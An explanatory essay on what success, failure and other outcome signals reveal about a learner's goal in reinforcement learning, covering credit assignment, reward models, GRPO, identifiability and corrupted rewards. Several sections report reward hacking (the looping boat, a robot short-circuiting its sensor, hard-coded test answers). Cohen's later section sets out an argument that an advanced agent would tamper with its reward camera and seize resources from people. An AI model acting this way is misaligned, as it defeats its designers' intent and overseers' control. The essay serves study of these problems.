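# What Success, Failure and Other Outcome Signals Tell a Learner About Its Goal

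## The signals an environment returns and what has to be inferred from them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, its environment returns a signal, and the agent changes how it acts next time. The agent might be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each moment the environment is in some *state*, such as where the objects are and how much charge the battery holds. The agent picks an *action*, and the state changes. An *episode*, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete attempt, from first state to last. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and learning means changing this policy.

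A *reward function* is a rule that gives each situation or step a number for how good it is. Adding up the rewards over an episode gives the *return*. Designers often make later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that an episode with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ has the return

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives after twenty steps adds only about 1.2 to the return. The agent tries to find a policy with a high average return. In the standard set-up, described in Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the agent starts out knowing the possible states and the available actions, but not what the actions do or how the rewards arise.

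The *intended goal* is what the designer or user wants. An agent can become very good at earning a signal that represents this goal poorly, so how well an agent learns is a separate question from how much its signals reveal about the goal.

### Clearing a table

A household robot clears the table after dinner. When it stops, the environment returns the word "success", a kitchen with the dishes now in the dishwasher, and a battery reading 12% lower than before. These are three kinds of *outcome signal*, which means anything the environment returns after an action or an attempt. The first is a verdict of success or failure, the second is a change of state, and the third is a change in a resource.

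Suppose the verdict comes from a camera above the table, with a rule that returns "success" when the camera reads "empty". Then at least three goals fit the evening. The robot's job may be to produce an empty table, to get the dishes into the dishwasher, or to make the sensor read "empty". They come apart only if something else happens:

| What happens | Is the table empty? | Are the dishes in the dishwasher? | Does the sensor read "empty"? |
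|---|---|---|---|
| The robot loads every dish and nothing else is on the table | yes | yes | yes |
| The robot sweeps the dishes onto the floor | yes | no | yes |
| The robot loads every dish and leaves a vase behind | no | yes | no |
| A napkin lands on the camera and the dishes stay put | no | no | yes |

Only the top row took place. A hundred more evenings like it would leave the three goals exactly as level as before, since they disagree only about episodes that the robot hasn't had. (Mathematicians study which reward functions stay level even with unlimited data, under the name *identifiability*.)

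The change of state carries more detail than the verdict, but it doesn't show whether the change was good. Dishes in the dishwasher are a good result unless one of them is a crystal glass that the owner washes by hand. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) also use the example of a household robot, one that arrives already trained but still has to learn where its new owners like things put away. They count any information about the state, such as an arrangement of objects on a shelf, as a measurement of what people want. But they say the meaning of human feedback depends on its context: who the person is, what the task is, and what has just happened between the person and the machine.

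Battery loss looks easier to read, because less charge is surely worse than more. Yet 12% is a fair price for a cleared table and a waste if the robot spent it circling the kitchen with one fork. It also matters what is left. Going from 90% to 78% costs the robot almost nothing, while going from 13% to 1% may strand it halfway to its charger. If $B$ is the worth of what the episode achieved and $v(c)$ the worth of having charge $c$, the episode was worth

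$$B - [\,v(c) - v(c-12)\,]$$

and the reading "12% lower" fixes neither $B$ nor $v$.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) shows the same thing with water in a simulation. A learning agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of "fitness" for every time step on which it was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, the one that led to the most fitness over a lifetime of 75,000 steps punished thirst by giving a hungry agent −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst included some penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, and fitness peaked when the extra penalty for thirst was 0.04. Water was useful only because it let the agent eat, and only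 up to a point, since some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time but left it with less fitness.

Poole and Mackworth's chapter has a similar case in a game where monsters damage the agent. The agent loses 10 points when it is hit, but only if it is already damaged. One square repairs damage, but visiting it seems useless until the agent has learned that being damaged is bad. The agent has to discover that damage is bad by chance while seeking prizes, in a world it knows only as 250 unlabelled states.

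### Three questions about one outcome

The kitchen robot's "success" signal leaves three questions open: which of its steps brought the success about, what the success was a sign of, and whether the verdict was correct. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps caused an outcome. *Reinforcement Learning Problem* gives the example of a dog whose owner comes home to a mess and says "bad dog". The dog must work out which of the many things it did that day the reprimand was for. With language models, the sequence of steps can be very long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, puts one written solution to a maths problem at 500 to more than 30,000 tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time). When a model works as an agent, browsing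 or writing code, an episode lasts 10 to 100 or more turns and routinely passes 100,000 tokens. If the only feedback is a failure at the end, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

Besides the problem of length, Zhang proves that a record of the text, the action and the outcome can leave open even whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose, to adapt the argument to a kitchen robot, that the plates are greasy on half of all evenings. The robot rinses only greasy plates, using a sensor whose readings are not in the log, and every evening ends in success. If greasy plates would have failed without the rinse and rinsing would have done the other plates no harm, rinsing adds 50 percentage points to the chance of success. If greasy plates would have been fine anyway and rinsing the others would have made them slip and break, rinsing takes 50 points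 away. The log is identical in both cases, so no analysis of the log can tell them apart.

An experiment can estimate how much the rinse contributed to the return. If someone can put the kitchen back exactly as it was before the rinse, and run the rest of the evening with and without it under the same conditions, the average difference in return over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate. This is often possible in simulators, but mostly not in real kitchens or on live websites.

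A learner that knows exactly which actions caused an outcome still has to infer what that outcome indicates about its goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a boat-racing game in which the company's researchers assumed that a player's score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The game gave points for hitting targets along the way. The agent they trained found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored higher than it could have by completing the course. The agent had learned which actions produced points, so credit assignment had worked very well. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, retells a milder case from Sony AI's agent for the driving game Gran Turismo. The designers rewarded progress around the track, and the agent learned to sit behind a fast opponent, where it made plenty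 of progress without risking a collision. The designers had to add a reward for overtaking.

The third question is whether a particular verdict is correct. Even if everyone agrees that "success" should mean an empty table, tonight's "success" may be wrong because of the napkin. A success signal for an attempt that did not achieve the intended goal is a *false positive*. This question overlaps with whether the signal stands for the right thing, because a signal that stands for the wrong thing will regularly produce false positives. More evenings or a second camera can help with an occasional misreading, but not with a rule that measures the wrong thing. When an agent earns the success signal without achieving the intended goal, as the boat did, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

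### Where the reward comes from

In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. By this convention, reward comes from outside the agent. The field's standard textbook, quoted in the blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, explains that the reward computation defines the agent's task, so it "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily".

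Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, objects that the world only changes state, and that the agent interprets the change as good or bad. The blog post takes up this argument from posts by Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii, and compares reward with colour. Photons reach the eye, but the brain constructs the colour. In the same way, plates move from a table to a dishwasher, and something has to judge that this is an improvement.

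Singh and colleagues, including the textbook's co-author Andrew Barto, combine most of both views. They call the two-box diagram "seriously misleading" as a model of animals, and split the environment into an external part, which contains the food and water, and an internal part. The critic, the component that computes reward, is in the internal part, so it is inside the organism but outside the part that learns. This meets the textbook's requirement that the learner be unable to rewrite its own reward, and also Goldberg's that nothing in the outside world emit rewards.

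Whether the reward sits outside or inside the agent matters in practice. Mathewson points out that an external reward lets researchers compare several agents fairly against one standard, while an internal reward frees whoever builds the environment from having to design one. Mathewson also says that rewards come from the people who write them. In pole balancing, long a common first task for students, somebody decided that keeping the pole upright longer was better and coded that. Even Go, where the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, required a decision. Human rule sets differ on some rare final positions, so AlphaGo's programmers adopted rules that give every game a computable score.

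Singh and colleagues note that the theory and the algorithms for training a policy are insensitive to where the rewards come from, but the source matters to anyone who wants to infer a goal. The textbook treats a reward as something to observe, while Goldberg treats the change of state as the observation and the reward as a judgement about it that may be mistaken. Goldberg's description fits the table robot better, since its "success" came from a camera and a rule that somebody wrote.

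### Training on a signal, or fitting a reward model to it

A learner can use outcomes most directly by making the actions that preceded a success more likely and those that preceded a failure less likely. A policy can improve this way for a long time without anyone determining what "success" stands for.

The alternative is to collect episodes with their outcomes and fit a *reward model*, an estimate of the reward function that can then score new episodes or train a policy. Metz and colleagues write the true function as $r$ and the estimate as $\hat r$, and stress that nobody has access to $r$. They add that a true $r$ may not exist in matters of taste.

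Most reward models for chat systems learn from pairs of answers, where a person has marked the better one. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to fit one to plain successes and failures instead, with no need for pairs. The result is an *outcome reward model*. It reads a solution and gives, at each token, a probability $p$ that the solution will turn out correct. With $r = 1$ for a success and $r = 0$ for a failure, training lowers the loss

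$$-\left[\,r \log p + (1-r)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

averaged over the tokens. A prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.1 if the solution was correct and 2.3 if it was wrong. Every token gets the label of the whole solution, including tokens in a botched step that happened not to matter. And what the model learns to predict is the signal. Fit one to the table robot's evenings, some of them with a napkin on the camera, and a perfect fit will give the napkin a high score.

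*Outcome supervision* gives feedback once, on the whole episode, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a language task, using grade-school maths problems. Outcome supervision alone reached a similar rate of wrong final answers with less labelling, but getting correct reasoning steps required process supervision or a reward model that imitates it. Their best results cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%. A more recent paper, *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), treats it as settled that step labels often reveal errors that can't be seen from final answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions that step labels mark whether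 a step is correct, and a correct step may not lead anywhere useful.

A *verifier* is a program or model that marks an attempt as correct or incorrect. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, for training a language model on a verifier's outputs. The method keeps the objective that developers already used with human feedback but replaces the reward model with a checking function $v$. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy maximises the average of $v(x,y)$ minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists unit tests as a check for code, proof checkers for logic, symbolic algebra for maths, database lookups for facts, and wins and losses for games. According to the guide, the key advantage of the method is that it avoids reward-model error, and it can fail only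 when an incorrect answer passes the check.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models on three kinds of label for the same maths solutions: labels for each step, labels for the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. A large reward model trained on process feedback supplied the first two. Step labels did best at every amount of data, but whole-solution labels also clearly beat the answer check. The paper explains the second result by noting that an answer check passes solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, though it cautions that its problem set arguably overstates this weakness.

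RLVR still needs a way to turn a verdict into a change of policy. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice trained a second model, often as large as the policy, to estimate how well an attempt should be going. GRPO drops it and compares attempts with each other. The policy answers the same question several times (64 in the original work), each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

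$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeekMath scored its answers with a reward model, while much of the later work uses a verifier's 0 or 1. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If seven pass, each success gets about +0.4 and the one failure about −2.6. So the same verdict on the same answer can change the policy a lot or very little, depending on how the other attempts went.

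There is no such contrast within an answer. *VeriGate* (2026) adds step-level supervision to GRPO because GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, whether the step is good or bad. Zhang calls this uniform advantage crude but grants that it works for shorter episodes. DeepSeekMath already had a variant with process supervision, in which a reward model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards.

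When all the attempts at a question fail, comparing them gives no signal. Every reward equals the mean, so the advantage is zero for every token in the group, as *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the use of a single number as the reward, not to reinforcement learning itself. Programs that crash on different lines all score zero, even though the coding environment has often also produced *rich feedback*, a response that shows what happened. In one of the paper's examples, the feedback reports a division by zero on line 73 and the input that triggered it.

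## Mathematical results on which goals outcomes can tell apart

Unlimited outcome data would eliminate sampling error, but many different reward functions would still fit the data. This is harmless when the same behaviour is best under all of them, but sometimes the best behaviour differs greatly between them, and the data can't be used to determine which reward function is right.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out when the ambiguity matters. They write $R^*$ for the true reward function and treat a data source as a function $f$ from a reward function to the data it would produce. If people compare episodes, for example, $f(R^*)$ could be the ranking of all possible episodes by their return under $R^*$. With unlimited data, a sensible learner ends up with some reward function $R'$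 that produces the same data, so that $f(R') = f(R^*)$. Usually many reward functions meet this condition. The data source therefore sorts all reward functions into groups that produce the same data, and even with unlimited data the learner can find out only which group contains $R^*$.

Whether that is enough depends on what the reward function is for. Let $g$ be the function that takes a reward function to whatever somebody wants from it, such as the best policy for a particular kitchen. The ambiguity is harmless if reward functions that produce the same data always give the same result:

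$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

A learner can't tell from a ranking of episodes whether someone doubled every reward, but this doesn't matter because doubling leaves the best policy unchanged. Ambiguity in the data also carries over to anything the learner computes from it. For example, if two reward functions give identical returns, they also get identical verdicts under a rule that passes any return above 7.

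### Potential shaping

A less obvious change that keeps the best policy is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with 0 for states that end the episode. Then replace the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

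At each step the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. What it gains on entering a state, it loses again on leaving, so over a whole episode almost everything cancels. Only the potential of the starting state $s_0$ is left:

$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

All episodes that begin in the same state lose the same amount, so their order can't change.

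For example, suppose a robot is clearing dishes in a kitchen with three states: the dishes are on the table, on the counter, or in the dishwasher, where the episode ends. From the table, the robot can put them straight in the dishwasher for a reward of 5, or stack them on the counter for 0 and then load them for 10. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Original reward | Shaped, with Φ(table) = 4 and Φ(counter) = 10 | Shaped, with Φ(table) = 0 and Φ(counter) = 10 |
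|---|---|---|---|
| Table to dishwasher | 5 | 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 |
| Table to counter | 0 | 0 + 9 − 4 = 5 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Counter to dishwasher | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| **Return for going straight** | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| **Return for stacking first** | 9 | 5 | 9 |

Stacking first scores 4 points higher in every column. But the original reward gives points for loading the dishwasher, while both shaped versions give points for stacking and none for loading. Anyone who inferred the owner's wishes from the shaped rewards would conclude that the owner likes plates piled on the counter. A robot trained on them would still load the dishwasher, because if leaving the dishes on the counter for another step was worth 0 originally, it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 after shaping.

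### What returns, comparisons and demonstrations leave open

Skalse and colleagues prove that a learner that sees every possible episode with its exact return can determine the reward function except for two things: potential shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state, and the rewards for steps that no episode can reach. For example, the rewards in the right-hand column of the table give the same returns as the original, 5 and 9, so the learner can't tell from exact returns whether the robot earned 10 points for loading or 9 for stacking. This failure of credit assignment is harmless for anybody who only wants the best policy in this kitchen.

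The requirement to cover "every possible episode" is demanding because it includes evenings that no reasonable robot would produce, such as ones where it sweeps everything onto the floor. A log of evenings under one policy covers far less, and Zhang's example of the rinsing robot showed that such a log may not be enough to determine even whether a step helped.

Comparisons of episodes reveal a little less than exact returns. A common model has a person choose between two episodes, with more mistakes when the returns are close:

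$$P(\text{choose episode 2}) = \frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the person picks a return of 9 over a return of 5 about 98% of the time, but picks 9 over 8 only 73% of the time, so the learner can infer the size of the gap from the rate of mistakes. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, the learner can determine the reward function except for the rewards on unreachable steps and any potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. The middle column of the table is now also possible, since it lowers both returns by 4.

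A person who never makes a mistake is less informative than one who sometimes does, because flawless choices reveal the order of the episodes but not the size of the gaps between them. The gaps matter when chance is involved. For example, an evening might end with everything broken (worth 0), half the table cleared, or all of it cleared (worth 10). The order is the same whether the half-cleared table is worth 2 or 8. But if the robot has to choose between a certain half-cleared table and a coin flip between the other two results, which averages 5, it should flip the coin if the half-cleared table is worth 2 but not if it is worth 8. However, the advantage of noisy choices depends on people making mistakes at exactly the rates in the formula.

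Demonstrations of the best policy rule out the fewest goals, because they only show which actions are best. If the owner always stacks the dishes first, carrying them straight over might be worth 8.9 or −1,000. The demonstrations put almost no constraint on rewards in states the owner never visits. A demonstrator who makes more mistakes when less is at stake reveals more, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how much better one action is than another, as it does when a person makes mistakes in comparisons.

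Even so, almost all of these sources are good enough for finding the best policy if the environment stays the same. The exception is perfect comparisons, which fall short in some environments. The ambiguity causes much more trouble when someone learns a reward function in one environment and uses it in another. A demonstrator's choices depend on each action's average reward over its possible outcomes. Suppose one glass in ten breaks in the old dishwasher. A reward of 1 for an intact glass and 0 for a broken one averages 0.9 per glass, and so does a reward of 0 for an intact glass and 9 for a broken one. If a new dishwasher breaks half the glasses, the averages become 0.5 and 4.5, so the second reward function scores the new dishwasher much higher than the old one.

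Skalse and colleagues show that if a data source reveals only such averages, the learned reward function can imply any value, however wrong, for any action whose consequences have changed. Exact returns would have resolved the question about the glasses, because an evening with a broken glass would have had a visibly higher or lower return. Combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity when each distinguishes some reward functions that the other can't. Within a single environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities, so the paper suggests collecting data from several environments.

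These results all assume that the true reward function generates the data in the way the learner supposes. Skalse and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, and it is the main problem for the robot with the camera above the table.

### Three goals for one success signal

The table-clearing robot had three candidate goals: an empty table, dishes in the dishwasher, and a sensor that reads "empty". Each can serve as a hypothesis about when the environment returns "success". A learner can start by giving each a probability of 1/3 and then update by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each goal $g$ by how likely the verdict was if $g$ was right, and rescales so that the total is 1:

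$$P(g \mid \text{success}) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{h} P(\text{success} \mid h)\,P(h)}$$

Here $h$ runs over all three goals. If success comes exactly when the goal holds, then $P(\text{success} \mid g)$ is 1 if $g$ held that evening and 0 if it didn't. On a normal evening all three goals hold, so each keeps probability (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 1/3. Now suppose the robot tips the dishes into the bin and still gets "success". The table is empty and the sensor reads "empty", but the dishes are not in the dishwasher, so the probability of the dishwasher goal drops to 0 and the other two rise to (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2.

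| What happened before the verdict "success" | Empty table | Dishes in the dishwasher | Sensor reads "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal evening, or a hundred of them | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The dishes went into the bin | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Something covered the sensor and the dishes stayed on the table | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Failures can be just as useful. A "failure" on the evening with the forgotten vase would also eliminate the dishwasher goal. But a robot that works well in an ordinary kitchen may not have such an evening for years.

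After the evening with the covered sensor, the learner is certain that the goal is the sensor reading. It has correctly found what causes the signal, but the owner didn't buy a camera just to have it read "empty". A fourth hypothesis is that the owner wants an empty table and checks it with a camera that wrongly reads "empty" when a napkin covers it. This hypothesis predicts "success" on exactly the same evenings as the hypothesis that the goal is the sensor reading, so if the two start out equally likely, they stay equally likely after any number of evenings, including those when the camera is covered. Separating them takes knowledge from outside the signal, such as the fact that people use cameras to check on tables.

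So more data leads a learner towards whatever causes the signal, which need not be the intended goal. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an older account of reinforcement learning, Legg and Hutter (2006) relied on this search for the cause. They wanted to give goals to agents that don't understand language, so they added a reward channel with "the simplest possible semantics" and left the agent to work out what causes the reward. They also remarked that an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum forever.

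### Testing the reward against what it stands for

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent capable enough to test for itself where its reward comes from. They conclude that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", where the message is the reward and the referent is whatever the designer meant the reward to indicate.

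In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. Two models fit all its past rewards. In the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it equals the number that the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, no amount of data will separate the two models. If the agent holds a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera, the reward will match the number on the paper. This rules out the distal model and gives the agent reason to control what the camera sees. The test could not have supported the distal model over the proximal one, because the reward reaches the agent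 through the camera.

Cohen and Hutter describe where this might end in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. An agent that wants the camera to see a 1 forever can always use more energy to guard it against asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, until there is none left for people. The full argument rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
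2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes into account what information is worth.
3. It has no strong prior bias towards the distal model.
4. Experiments to separate the models cost it little.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, gaining the power to secure its reward is probably possible.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest it can win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the test, and the last two make the result dangerous. Cohen gives examples where some of the assumptions fail. For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is so much simpler than "reward comes from a computer on planet Earth that judges the game" that a rational agent would never check, so assumption 3 fails. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would lose too much reward by experimenting, so assumption 4 fails. Cohen has also designed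 an agent that violates assumption 2.

To fix this, one of the interviewers proposed holding up a sheet of paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent would need some signal for "doesn't count", such as a button that someone presses. The proximal model would then become "the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which fits just as well and is only slightly more complicated. Enough such tricks might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent ignores it, and Cohen would like people to investigate this.

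A more fundamental objection is that agents may not pursue reward at all. Alex Turner argues in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward in training strengthens whatever computations came before it. If a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in the bin, this strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may come to know about the button, but it has never been rewarded for pursuing it, so it has no obvious reason to start. Selecting for high reward also need not produce reward-seekers. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The essay covers only methods that directly make rewarded actions more likely, without an explicit model of the environment. In 2025 Turner conceded part of the argument,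 noting that language models can already think about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts".

Readers raised a similar point under Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. They argued that an agent could work out that its reward comes from the camera and have no interest in the camera, just as a monk can hypothesise that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse to try them. Cohen answered that the agent's deeper motives don't matter, because an agent that refines its idea of success according to the rewards it observes, and then pursues success, is maximising reward for practical purposes. Cohen also told Hear This Idea that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation as evidence about what it should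 be doing, and asked whether anything could, without trying to, maximise reward far better than people do.

Cohen's argument works well for an agent that plans with an explicit model of where its reward comes from. It is much less clear that the argument describes a network whose habits come from past reinforcement. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A later post by Turner points out that reward hacking, such as hard-coding the answers to a test, is different from seeking reward for its own sake. This dispute is over what trained agents come to pursue, and it does not affect the point about evidence. Turner's red object is one more goal that fits every reward the agent has received. Experiments are needed to find out which of these goals a trained agent ends up with.

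### When the reward itself may be wrong

A learner might try to protect itself by treating the observed reward as fallible evidence about a true reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied how far this gets. In their model each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

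$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

This covers the boat that circled in a lagoon for points, earning a high observed reward but a low true reward. It also covers a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

Everitt and colleagues prove that without any limit on the corruption, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst possible policy. Regret is how much less true reward a policy collects than the best policy would have. The proof pairs any world with a mirror world in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption function cancels the difference, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both, and over $t$ steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to exactly $t$, so a high total in one means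 a low total in the other. The robot could stay out of the shower and bake cakes, but it can't tell whether the corrupt reward is the one for the shower or the one for cakes.

This is not very surprising, since the observed reward then has no reliable connection to the true one. The next result is more discouraging because it holds in much easier worlds, where the agent can get to any state and stay there, many states have a high true reward, and at most two states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximises observed reward with a Bayesian agent that maximises its best estimate of the true reward. For almost any prior, there is a world where both lose $1 - 1/n$ of true reward per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The Bayesian agent fails too because, although it takes into account that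 some rewards are wrong, it has no way to find out which.

The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a shower gives the maximum reward reading to anyone standing in it, no observation made elsewhere can contradict that reading. Everitt and colleagues address this by letting the agent receive information about states other than its current one, which they call *decoupled* feedback.

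Their smallest example has two states, say a kitchen and a bathroom, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one room corrupts the observations made there. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it observes a reward of 0 while in the kitchen and 1 while in the bathroom. Both observations may be correct, both true rewards may be 0 with the bathroom corrupt, or both may be 1 with the kitchen corrupt. The agent can rule out only a true reward of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the bathroom, because both rooms would have to be corrupt. Now suppose the agent can observe both rooms' rewards from each room, and both times it observes 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the bathroom. It then knows that these are the true rewards, because any others would require both rooms to be corrupt.

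In general, let $q$ be the largest number of states that may be corrupt. The agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one state that is known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case a majority vote must be right, because at most $q$ of the votes are wrong. With one corrupt state, three viewpoints are always enough. (Two were enough for the kitchen and the bathroom because they happened to agree.)

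The extra information might come from a person who occasionally evaluates a situation carefully, from watching a supervisor act, or from stories about what people value. For the table-clearing robot, it could come from the owner walking in the next morning, when a napkin on last night's camera no longer matters. But this remedy works for errors that depend on where the agent is when it makes the observation. If every check uses the rule that an empty table means success, every check will count an evening that left the dishes on the floor as a success. Everitt and colleagues note that no agent can distinguish a world without corruption from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way, and that mistakes in people's own evaluations probably need different assumptions.

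They also suggest that the agent pick at random among states with high observed reward, rather than head for the state with the highest. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, the agent will usually land in a good one.

### What a single number can express

The results so far assume that a true reward function exists. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) found the exact conditions under which this is true. They describe a goal as preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions), or between lotteries over histories.

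Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility. The preferences must cover every pair of options, though they may be indifferent between them, and must not go round in circles. If an apple is better than a banana, then a coin flip between an apple and chocolate must be better than the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate. And if a banana is in between an apple and chocolate, some mixture of the two must be exactly as good as the banana. The new axiom concerns time. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, but it may not reverse their order. If and only if all five hold, there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that the value $u$ of a step followed by a history $h$ is

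$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The reward is then unique except for its scale. Potential shaping no longer produces other rewards that fit these preferences, because the preferences also cover short pieces of history and histories that could never happen, and no real set of outcomes includes either.

Some reasonable goals fail the conditions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) describes tasks that can't be captured by any *Markov* reward, which is a reward that depends only on the most recent experience. In one kind of task, the agent must act differently in two states, but it can choose which action goes with which state. For example, a robot must put cups in one cupboard and plates in the other, and either cupboard will do for the cups. If the reward ignores what the robot did earlier and makes both arrangements optimal, then putting both cups and plates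 in the left cupboard must also be optimal. Later work by the same group fixes this by adding memory to the state, so that the reward for the plates can depend on where the cups went. In another kind of task, the goal specifies what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this kind because their definition of a goal treats two policies that produce identical histories as equally good.

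A goal with a limit, such as "clear as many dishes as possible, but keep the average battery use below 12%", can also violate the axioms about mixtures, because mixing a plan that breaks the limit with one that uses little battery can bring the average back within it. A goal that reflects an attitude to risk, such as one that penalises uneven results, can violate the axiom about time, since the best next step may depend on how lucky the agent has been so far. As in the cupboard example, letting the reward depend on a longer record of what has happened can fix this second violation.

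## Mathematical results on how much outcome data a learner needs

Even unlimited data can leave several goals standing, and real learners have far less. How far a limited number of episodes will go depends first on how often the learner succeeds. Suppose an attempt passes with probability $p$. Information theory measures what an observer learns from the result, on average, by its *entropy*, in bits:

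$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A task that the learner passes half the time gives 1 bit of information per attempt, the same as the toss of a fair coin. A task that it passes 1% or 99% of the time gives only about 0.08 bits per attempt on average, because the result is nearly always the expected one. At a 1% pass rate, a success gives 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure gives only about 0.01 bits.

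If a learner has a 1% chance of passing a question, eight attempts will all fail with probability $0.99^8$, or about 92%. GRPO trains a learner by comparing its attempts at the same question, so the learner gets no training signal when they all fail. Even with 64 attempts, the number used in the original work on GRPO, this happens 53% of the time.

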